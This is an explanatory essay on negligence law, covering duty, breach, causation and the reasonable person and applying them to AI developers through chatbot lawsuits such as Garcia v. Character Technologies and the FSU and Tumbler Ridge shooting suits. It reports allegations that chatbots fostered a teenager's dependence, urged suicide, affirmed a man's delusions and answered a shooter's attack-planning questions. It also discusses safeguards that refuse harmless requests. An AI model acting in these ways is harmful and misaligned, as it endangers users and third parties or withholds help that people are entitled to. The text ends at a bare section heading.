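# Negligence law: duty, breach, causation, damages and the reasonable person, with their application to developers of general-purpose AI

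## What a negligence claim requires, and when a duty of care is owed

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Trespass and defamation are torts, and so is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The person who sues is the plaintiff (English courts now say "claimant"), who normally wants money from the defendant. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant meant any harm, and a defendant who loses a negligence case does not go to prison for it.

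A negligence plaintiff must show carelessness, which separates negligence from strict liability. In most of the US, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every known precaution. Products liability is a set of special rules, partly strict, for harm from defective products. If one bottle in a batch leaves the factory cracked and cuts a customer, the customer can recover without proving that anyone was careless. Claims about a bad design or a missing warning are less strict. In much of the US, they depend on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is nearly the same test as negligence.

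Lawyers tend to plead negligence and products liability together, including in suits against AI companies. A products liability claim requires a product, and American courts disagree about whether an app is one. A negligence claim does not depend on that question because it is based on the defendant's conduct.

### The elements and who decides them

To win in negligence, a plaintiff has to establish five things:

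1. Duty of care: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm the plaintiff, or people in the plaintiff's position.
2. Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, normally the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances.
3. Factual causation: the harm would not have happened but for the breach.
4. Proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness: the harm falls inside the legal limit on which consequences of a breach the defendant must pay for.
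5. Damage: the plaintiff suffered harm of a kind for which courts award money.

Many textbooks count four, because they put both kinds of causation under one heading.

A loader in a hurry secures scaffolding poles on a lorry with one strap where the job needs three, and on a roundabout the poles slide off and break a cyclist's leg. The loader owed the cyclist a duty of care, since courts settled long ago that people who put vehicles on the road owe care to other road users. Using one strap was a breach if a reasonable loader would have used more. Factual causation holds if three straps would have kept the poles in place. It would fail if a drunk driver had rammed the lorry so hard that no strapping would have held. Proximate cause is met because a broken leg is the kind of harm that makes loose poles dangerous, but it might not be met for burns the cyclist suffered in a hospital fire a week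 later. The damage is the broken leg, the pain and the lost wages, and the haulage firm pays because employers are liable for their staff's carelessness at work. If the poles had landed on an empty road, nobody would have had a claim, even though the loader would have been just as careless.

The plaintiff must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities (in American terms, by a preponderance of the evidence), which means showing that they are more likely than not to be true. Whether the defendant owed a duty is a question of law for the judge. In a US jury trial, the jurors decide the other issues, unless the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable jurors could reach only one conclusion. English courts almost never use juries in negligence cases, so the judge decides all the issues.

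This makes duty more important than the lorry example suggests. A US defendant can file a motion to dismiss at the start of a case, arguing that it owed the plaintiff no duty of care even if every allegation in the complaint is true. If the judge agrees, the case usually ends before the defendant has handed over many internal documents and before any jury has heard about them. Otherwise, the defendant's next chance to end the case is usually summary judgment, when the judge considers whether the evidence gathered by both sides leaves anything for a jury to decide.

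### Donoghue v Stevenson and MacPherson v Buick

On 26 August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer at a café in Paisley, near Glasgow. The bottle was made of dark glass, so nobody could see what was inside. Donoghue drank some of the ginger beer. She said that when her friend poured out the rest, the decomposing remains of a snail came out with it. She claimed to have suffered shock and gastroenteritis, and sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500.

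Donoghue had no contract with anyone, because her friend had bought the drink, and had bought it from the café rather than from Stevenson. This nearly defeated her claim, because for ninety years courts had tied a manufacturer's duty largely to contract. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver who was lamed when the coach collapsed sued the man who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep it in repair. The driver lost because he was not a party to that contract. Courts made exceptions for things dangerous in themselves, such as guns and poisons, and for defects that a seller knew about and hid, but ginger beer fit neither exception. Only three years before Donoghue's case reached the House of Lords, the Scottish appeal court had rejected claims over dead mice in ginger beer.

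The House of Lords found for Donoghue in 1932, by three votes to two. Lord Atkin, in the majority, looked for a general idea behind the cases in which courts had found a duty, and took it from the question that prompts the parable of the Good Samaritan, "who is my neighbour?" He held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour, meaning anyone so "closely and directly affected" by their act that they ought to have that person in mind when they decide what to do. The harm must therefore be foreseeable, and the relationship must be close enough, a requirement that later judges called proximity.

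The rule that decided the case was narrower. A manufacturer owes the consumer reasonable care if it sells goods in a form meant to reach the consumer untouched, with no reasonable chance of anyone inspecting them on the way. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, asked, "If one step, why not fifty?" He argued that if makers of food owed such a duty, so did makers of everything else, including houses.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the House of Lords decided only whether Donoghue would have a claim if her story of a snail in her ginger beer was true. Nobody ever proved the story, because Stevenson died before any trial and his executors settled, reportedly for £200.

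New York's highest court had reached the same conclusion sixteen years earlier, in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he too had no contract with the manufacturer. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not tested it, although an inspection would have revealed the defect. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the maker owes those people a duty of care even without a contract. Lord Atkin cited the decision with approval.

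Buick had assembled the finished car and could not avoid liability by blaming the wheel-maker. Cardozo declined to say whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel-maker as well. That question bears on companies whose AI models other companies build into their products.

### How courts limit the principle

Read literally, the neighbour principle would create a duty to avoid almost any foreseeable harm. The House of Lords came close to that reading in *Anns v Merton* (1977), where a duty arose if harm to someone sufficiently close was foreseeable, unless there were policy reasons against it. The court then spent over a decade retreating from that position.

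In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), an investor had bought a company's shares in reliance on accounts that, it alleged, the auditors had checked carelessly. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed it no duty. For years afterwards, lawyers read the case as setting a three-part test for every claim: foreseeable harm, proximity, and whether a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". In the Supreme Court's decision in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), Lord Reed explained that *Caparo* had never laid down such a test. Courts follow earlier cases that establish a duty, and in new situations they extend the law in small steps from the closest decided cases, asking whether the extension would be fair. In *Robinson*, police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer had fallen on an elderly passer-by. She won because people who injure others by their own careless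 acts ordinarily owe them a duty, and the same rule applies to police officers.

American courts often start from the other end. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It binds nobody until a court adopts it, but judges lean on it heavily. Under its section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A court may lift the duty in exceptional cases, but it has to name a principle or policy that justifies doing so for a whole class of cases. States differ in how far they follow this, and in how much foreseeability counts at the duty stage. (Both systems are stingier with purely financial and emotional losses.)

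The two approaches give the same answer when a falling pole breaks someone's leg, but they could differ over a chatbot. Under section 7, a plaintiff with a physical injury starts with a presumption that a duty was owed. An English judge would first have to choose an analogy. The judge would start from *Donoghue* if a model's output is like the ginger beer or, if it is more like advice, from a line of cases in which courts have usually required the defendant to have taken on some responsibility towards the person relying on it.

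### Rescue, and the control of other people

The discussion so far concerns people who cause harm by what they do. A passer-by who watches a stranger's child drown in a shallow pond commits no tort in England or in most of the US, even if he could have saved the child by wading in and getting his shoes wet. Lord Hoffmann reasoned in *Stovin v Wise* (1996) that a duty to act intrudes further on a person's freedom than a duty to act carefully. He also raised the "why pick on me?" problem. A dozen people may have been standing round the pond, and it is hard to say why one of them should be liable rather than another.

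The law usually treats preventing someone else's violence as a kind of rescue, so there is usually no duty to control a third person either. The exceptions depend on a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. Schools have a duty to protect their pupils, as prisons do their inmates. Parents, employers and jailers may have to restrain those in their charge.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended the list of relationships that can create a duty of care. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told a psychologist there that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that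 a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", rejecting the objection that patients who fear exposure will stop talking to therapists or never seek treatment.

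Courts have kept the exception narrow. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court considered a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. The county released him, and he killed a boy within a day. The court found no duty to warn, largely because there was no identifiable victim to warn. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists.

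### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on an AI developer's duty of care came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had used Character.AI, a companion app on which users talk to invented personalities, and Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case go ahead. About two pages of her 49-page order deal with the duty of care.

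The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell, and they were fairly successful on that narrow point. Florida courts do not ordinarily hold a defendant liable for another person's suicide unless the defendant had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had taken custody of Sewell. She relied instead on the company's control over the app, but Conway observed that she had cited no authority for this argument.

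Conway then turned to a different line of Florida cases. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), where a trenching machine had struck a buried electric cable, the state's supreme court held that a duty arises whenever a human activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". An appeal court later added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers. Conway reasoned that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control it, so they owed a duty even without a special relationship.

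The ruling in Garcia's case is weak precedent. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she took Garcia's allegations as true and held only that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty. Other courts need not follow a federal trial judge. In July 2025 Conway refused to certify an early appeal, as *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records, so no higher court considered the point. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a hostile commentary on the order, expected the parties to fight over duty again at summary judgment, but the case settled in January 2026 before they did, and the facts were never proved. *Donoghue* founded the modern law even though the snail was never proved either, but it was a decision of the House of Lords, not a trial court.

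It is unclear how far this reasoning extends beyond companion apps. Garcia complained of characters that insisted they were real people, and of an app that did not check its users' ages. It may not help the developer of a general-purpose model to argue that it released a tool for homework and spreadsheets. Under the *McCain* test, duty depends on the general kind of risk that an activity creates, and the large developers publish documents about the dangers they have found in their own models.

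Conway also allowed the products claim against Google to proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component part, the underlying language model. Goldman thought this suggested that any company offering a model for use in someone else's app might be strictly liable for whatever the app does. In negligence, the same issue would raise the question Cardozo left open about the wheel-maker.

### Strangers whom a user harms

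Sewell used the product, but many of the newer suits concern people who never did. In one murder-suicide, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both estates have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News, the two estates plead the same causes of action, including negligent design. Their positions on duty differ, because any harm OpenAI caused Adams came through Soelberg's decision to kill her.

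The argument is furthest along in the litigation over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about the time and place that would maximise victims, and about the gun and ammunition to use. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August (Cross, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In September it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits, arguing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

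If the case is about a failure to warn, OpenAI has a strong defence. It was not anyone's therapist, and a Florida appeal court declined to impose the duty even on psychiatrists. Any threat to a campus crowd also looks more like *Thompson* than *Tarasoff*. *James v. Meow Media* (2002) helps OpenAI too. In that case, a federal appeal court held that makers of violent games and films owed no duty to the victims of a school shooter who had consumed their products, because the makers could not have foreseen such a reaction.

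Joshi would probably do better to argue that the case is about something OpenAI did. According to the authorities, ChatGPT answered the shooter's questions about the attack, whereas the game makers in *Meow Media* sold the same game to everyone and never heard from the shooter in that case. On this view, the claim falls under *McCain*, which bases duty on a general zone of risk, and OpenAI's ignorance of the particular plan matters less for duty, though it may matter a lot for breach and proximate cause. In another case, a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT, and who had reported the user to OpenAI by name, makes a similar argument. She pleads negligent entrustment, the tort of handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk friend. In the complaint, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to her "and other foreseeable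 victims" when it decided whether to restore or continue the user's access. Her case is also closer to *Tarasoff* than that of anyone at Florida State, because she was an identifiable victim.

These cases differ a good deal in what the company knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. According to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it had already banned the shooter's account over worrying chats, and the shooter then opened a second one. The victims and families say that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. It is harder for OpenAI to argue here that it could not have known, and the motions Weichel describes argue instead that the cases belong in a British Columbian court.

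OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm", according to The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). Plaintiffs may argue that this practice creates a duty, since someone who takes on a protective task can become liable for doing it badly. They would normally have to show that somebody relied on the practice or that it made matters worse, and a campus shooting victim with no connection to the company will struggle to show either. A duty to warn could also reduce users' privacy, because a company has to read conversations to report them, and the *Tarasoff* dissenters raised a similar concern about confidentiality in therapy.

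The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the US, could still defeat a claim after a court has found a duty. Joshi told the court in October that it does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Garcia*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, and an appeal court may well agree with him.

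No court appears to have ruled on an AI developer's duty of care between September and early December 2026, despite the many lawsuits filed. By early September, plaintiffs had brought more than 30 suits against AI companies over harms involving chatbot users, according to an NPR count in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). That count predates a further batch of suits from Tumbler Ridge. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints against the company from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. California's courts have gathered many of the private suits into a single coordinated proceeding, which seems a likely place for the next ruling on duty.

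Duty is probably one of the easier elements for an injured user to establish, at least in states that follow *McCain* or the Restatement. For an injured stranger it could go either way, because no appeal court seems to have decided whether a company whose model answers a would-be killer's questions has created a risk or merely failed to stop one. Evidence will matter in cases where staff had seen signs of danger, and some should become public because a California judge has ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, according to iNFOnews.ca's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The lack of an agreed standard for careful AI development is not yet an obstacle, because a duty requires the developer to take reasonable care without defining what that is.

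## The reasonable person and breach of duty

Courts work out what "reasonable care" requires when they decide whether the defendant breached the duty. They still start from the rule in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837).

Menlove built a hay rick near the boundary of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and let to tenants. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. Opinions differed on whether this rick would, but people warned Menlove about it repeatedly over five weeks. When he was told to take it down, he answered that "he would chance it". He had insured his own stock. He cut a chimney through the hay, which may have increased the risk, and the rick later burst into flames. The fire spread to his barn and stables, and from there to the cottages, which burned down.

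The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man in the same circumstances, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the only question was whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a standard.

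Chief Justice Tindal thought the defence's standard was the uncertain one. Judging each person by his own judgment would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", which he considered no rule at all. Juries had long been able to apply the prudent man's standard to people who borrowed or looked after other people's goods. The court refused a new trial, and Justice Park saw no reason to change the verdict "unless it were to increase the damages".

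One judge remarked that Menlove was obviously thinking of his insurance when he said he would chance it, so he might have lost even under the test he asked for. But the rule also binds people who are doing their best. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver.

Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic defence of the objective standard in *The Common Law* (1881). He wrote that the courts of heaven may make allowances for a man born hasty and awkward, but "his slips are no less troublesome to his neighbors". There is also a practical argument for the standard, since a court cannot easily tell how intelligent a defendant is, and the test Menlove proposed would give every defendant a reason to appear less intelligent.

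The objective standard is hard on people who cannot meet it. A learner driver who tries her hardest and still hits a lamp post has done nothing blameworthy, so for her negligence is close to strict liability. The usual answer is that a finding of negligence decides who bears the loss without passing moral judgment, and that the person who chose to drive has a weaker claim to escape the loss than the person she hurt. This answer is much less convincing for people with mental illness than for learner drivers, who choose to drive and carry insurance. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with paranoid schizophrenia set himself alight and burned the nephew who was trying to save him, and the Court of Appeal still measured him against a reasonable person in good mental health.

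### Allowances, and the professional's standard

Courts adjust the standard for some people. They compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a piece flew into one girl's eye. The injured girl lost her claim against the other because an ordinary 15-year-old would not have foreseen the injury. American courts usually hold a child to the adult standard when the child does something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving. A blind pedestrian has to take the care of a reasonable blind person, and someone in a sudden emergency only has to act as a reasonable person might in the same emergency. A New York court in 1941 excused a taxi driver who had leapt from his moving cab to escape a gunman inside it, although the cab then ran into a mother and her two children.

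The law holds professionals to a higher standard than laypeople. A surgeon must operate as a competent surgeon would. But competent surgeons disagree, and judges are badly placed to say which of them is right. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had given him no relaxant drug and had not held him down, and medical opinion was divided on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it, and the hospital won. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that a court may disregard expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, though judges seldom do so.

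### Weighing a precaution

The duty to be prudent does not specify which precautions a defendant should have taken. Judge Learned Hand supplied the best-known method for deciding this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a string of barges broke away from a Manhattan pier shortly after a tug's crew had readjusted the ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had made up a story to explain his absence.

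The court had to decide whether his absence counted as carelessness by the barge's owner, which would reduce what the owner could recover. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Judge Learned Hand put no figures into his negligence formula in United States v. Carroll Towing. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour with short January days, the barge's owner should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours.

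Suppose a company could add a safeguard to its chatbot for $3 million a year. The company expects four serious injuries a year among users without the safeguard and one with it, and each injury costs $2 million. The safeguard would prevent three injuries, or $6 million of loss, for $3 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if the safeguard also made the chatbot refuse many harmless requests, and legitimate users lost help worth $5 million a year, the burden would rise to $8 million. That is more than the $6 million of loss prevented, so leaving the safeguard out would be reasonable.

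The plaintiff, though, chooses which missing precaution to complain about. Her expert might propose a lighter version that runs only on accounts showing signs of distress. It would cost the company $1 million, deprive users of $500,000 worth of help and prevent two injuries. That is a total cost of $1.5 million to prevent $4 million in injuries, so the company would be negligent for leaving out the lighter version even though it could reasonably leave out the full one.

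Jurors rarely see a formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. English judges consider much the same factors without multiplying them, and may give them different weight. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the road. The club was not liable because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. Lord Reid added that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all, and he did not think the difficulty of precautions should count. On that view, $5 million of convenience to users would not excuse a substantial risk of injuring somebody else.

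### Custom, and accidents that suggest carelessness

A defendant often argues that it did what everyone else in the trade does. This is good evidence of reasonable care, because it suggests that further precautions were impractical or too expensive, but it does not settle the matter. If it did, a trade could avoid liability as long as all its members were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast sailed into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warnings, but these tugs, like many others, had none. Hand held the tug owners liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

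Conversely, a plaintiff may know that something went badly wrong but not what the defendant did. Courts then sometimes apply *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court let him win because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. In most American states, the doctrine allows but does not require jurors to infer negligence. Older versions require that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. The Restatement (Third) requires only that such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent.

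### Who is the reasonable AI developer?

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects courts to hold everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to experts, to the standard of a reasonably prudent AI modeller. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but nobody would have to adopt new research that has not yet become standard practice.

Among frontier AI developers, however, common practice is whatever a handful of companies do. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model from public release because it was so good at hacking. If a rival had released an equally capable model a month later, a jury might have thought the rival careless or Anthropic unusually cautious. *The T.J. Hooper* would help a plaintiff suing the rival, because some tugs did carry radios and Hand wrote of their owners that "they were right, and the others too slack".

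Courts judge conduct by what people knew when they acted. As Lord Denning put it in a 1954 case about a contaminated anaesthetic, they must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". With AI, what people know about the risks can change within months. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. Relying in June 2026 on safeguards that were adequate in February 2025 may have been careless. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also keep changing it after release, so a plaintiff can challenge its failure to update the model as well as its decision to launch it.

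A general-purpose model also has many more uses than a car. Nurses, novelists, worried parents and people who intend to overdose all ask it about overdoses, often in nearly the same words. A developer taking reasonable care has to account for all of them with one set of training choices and filters, which is why the users' $5 million matters in the invented example.

Written standards could fill some of the gap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues from the radio case that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. Its main candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework may not help a jury much, though. Choi points out that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts do not agree on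 how to measure the risks.

The developers' own safety frameworks are more specific. They set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The legislature also stated that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which is close to Hand's formula. A plaintiff can use a broken promise in a framework as evidence of breach, but not as proof, because courts are wary of punishing companies for setting themselves a higher standard than the law does. Breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself, but usually only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's act is mainly about catastrophes,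 so it would probably not help the family of a single user who killed himself.

Defendants will rely on the same documents. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI after he killed himself. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, "as shown by the safety scorecard" it publishes (quoted in Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. If they can prove it, the scorecard will not help OpenAI much, because the argument will be about whether the tests were good enough.

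### A malpractice standard for engineers

Some scholars would judge AI developers by the standard courts apply to doctors. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) suggests that customary care, a US standard similar to *Bolam*, may suit a field in which experts still disagree about method. An engineer who followed a recognised school of practice would not be negligent just because a rival school disapproved. Experts would have to testify about the custom, which would make it public, and plainly unacceptable practices would still lead to liability. Choi favours strict liability in the immediate term, then a malpractice standard for work that calls for discretionary judgment, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

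Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that a new standard of care would not be enough by itself. Doctors also have licensing boards, codes of conduct and a professional culture, and she thinks AI engineers need similar self-governing institutions before a malpractice rule would change how they work.

Her point seems right, and it counts against adopting the malpractice rule early. Medical custom comes from many doctors, most of whom have no stake in any particular lawsuit, while AI custom comes from a few companies that are likely to be defendants themselves. If courts deferred to AI custom now, they would give up their power under *The T.J. Hooper* to find an industry's customary practice negligent, in the industry where they may need that power most.

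### Proving carelessness from what the model did

Whatever the standard is, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer fell below it. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. Suppose a chatbot urges a child to kill himself, or agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to murder him. Ramakrishnan does not think the families would lose, because behaviour that bad usually leaves evidence of carelessness. But the expense and uncertainty of finding that evidence lower the settlement they can expect and may stop some from suing. They may also struggle to find an expert witness, because many people who understand these systems used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

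He proposes that courts borrow from *res ipsa loquitur*. If the plaintiff shows the model clearly malfunctioned, the jury may find a breach without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. A malfunction might mean conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or conduct that defies clear public expectations of safety. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count, and neither would giving the heights of local bridges to a lawyer who says he is researching AI liability.

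The analogy with the flour barrel is weakest on scale. A warehouse that drops a barrel has almost certainly been careless, but a model that produces billions of replies may occasionally produce a terrible one even if its developer took very good care. The inference of carelessness is much stronger when the model misbehaved for weeks or did the same thing to many users than when it gave a single bad answer. Under the milder version of the proposal, jurors could take this into account because they would be free to reject the inference. The stronger version would put a careful developer at more risk.

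Ramakrishnan is less hopeful because he thinks liability in general may discourage companies from studying the dangers of their models. Such research creates documents that help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid research, but regulators can make them test their products. He considers American regulation of AI models far too limited to do this, even though the public relies on developers to identify the risks. He thinks no rule about breach can solve the problem, and concludes that government or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

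### Negligence or strict liability

Some scholars would drop the inquiry into breach, at least for the most advanced models. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply strict liability to their development, as the law does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability fits because the makers of AI admit that they do not know what good or harm it can do. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone to develop a bioweapon.

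Weil's main objection to negligence is that it depends on a missing precaution, so a developer pays nothing if its model does harm in a way that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large unexplained risk can itself be careless, just as playing cricket on an unsuitable ground can be. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was unforeseeable. His reply works well for reckless releases, but less well for a release that looked sensible on the evidence and still killed someone. In that case, the choice is between leaving the loss with the victim and moving it to the company that profits.

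Ramakrishnan's best argument is that a strictly liable developer will make its model refuse too often, because it pays for all of the harm an answer causes and receives only a little of the benefit. For example, when people ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe, the answer helps nearly all of them, but a few will use it to harm themselves. Weil would solve this by subsidising beneficial AI development with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised company would save money by blocking that question, and his argument seems stronger.

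Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a disaster bankrupts the company either way, so it picks the more profitable option. Under negligence, the safer option gives the company some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of surviving. But this depends on jurors weighing marginal precautions calmly after a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Weil would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of his talk. If insurers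 could price the risk, the company would pay more upfront for the more dangerous release.

For ordinary injuries, negligence with some version of the malfunction inference seems to be the better rule, and courts can adopt it by building on existing cases. The argument for strict liability is strongest for catastrophes, but legislatures would probably have to impose it. American courts have mostly refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, to companies that merely sell dangerous things. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use does not count as abnormally dangerous.

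Breach will probably be harder to prove than duty in most suits against AI developers. Families will do best where emails show that managers cut short a test or ignored a warning, because a jury can see the same kind of carelessness as in Menlove without understanding how a model works. If the company tested seriously and did roughly what its rivals did, the plaintiff has to name a further precaution and show that it was worth its cost. The plaintiff needs figures to show this, and they are mostly in the company's own files, if the company collected them.

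## Factual causation and the harms that count

A careless defendant has to pay only if the carelessness made a difference. In 1966, three night watchmen in London began vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital casualty department. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who told her, without seeing the men, to send them home to their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died that afternoon of arsenic poisoning. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), his widow proved that the doctor should have examined him, but she lost because she could not prove that an examination would have saved him.

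Courts normally decide such cases with the but-for test. The judge starts from the harm (Barnett's death) and the breach (the failure to examine him), then asks whether the harm would still have happened if the doctor had been careful and everything else had stayed the same. A careful doctor would have admitted Barnett. But the staff would have needed hours to identify such a rare poisoning, and he would probably have died before anyone could give him the antidote, so under this test the doctor's mistake did not cause his death.

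"Probably" matters a great deal here. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital missed a boy's hip injury for five days, which cost him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the damages for the disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for it, because he would probably have been disabled anyway. (Some US states do compensate patients for a lost chance.)

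### Two fires, and an unknown source

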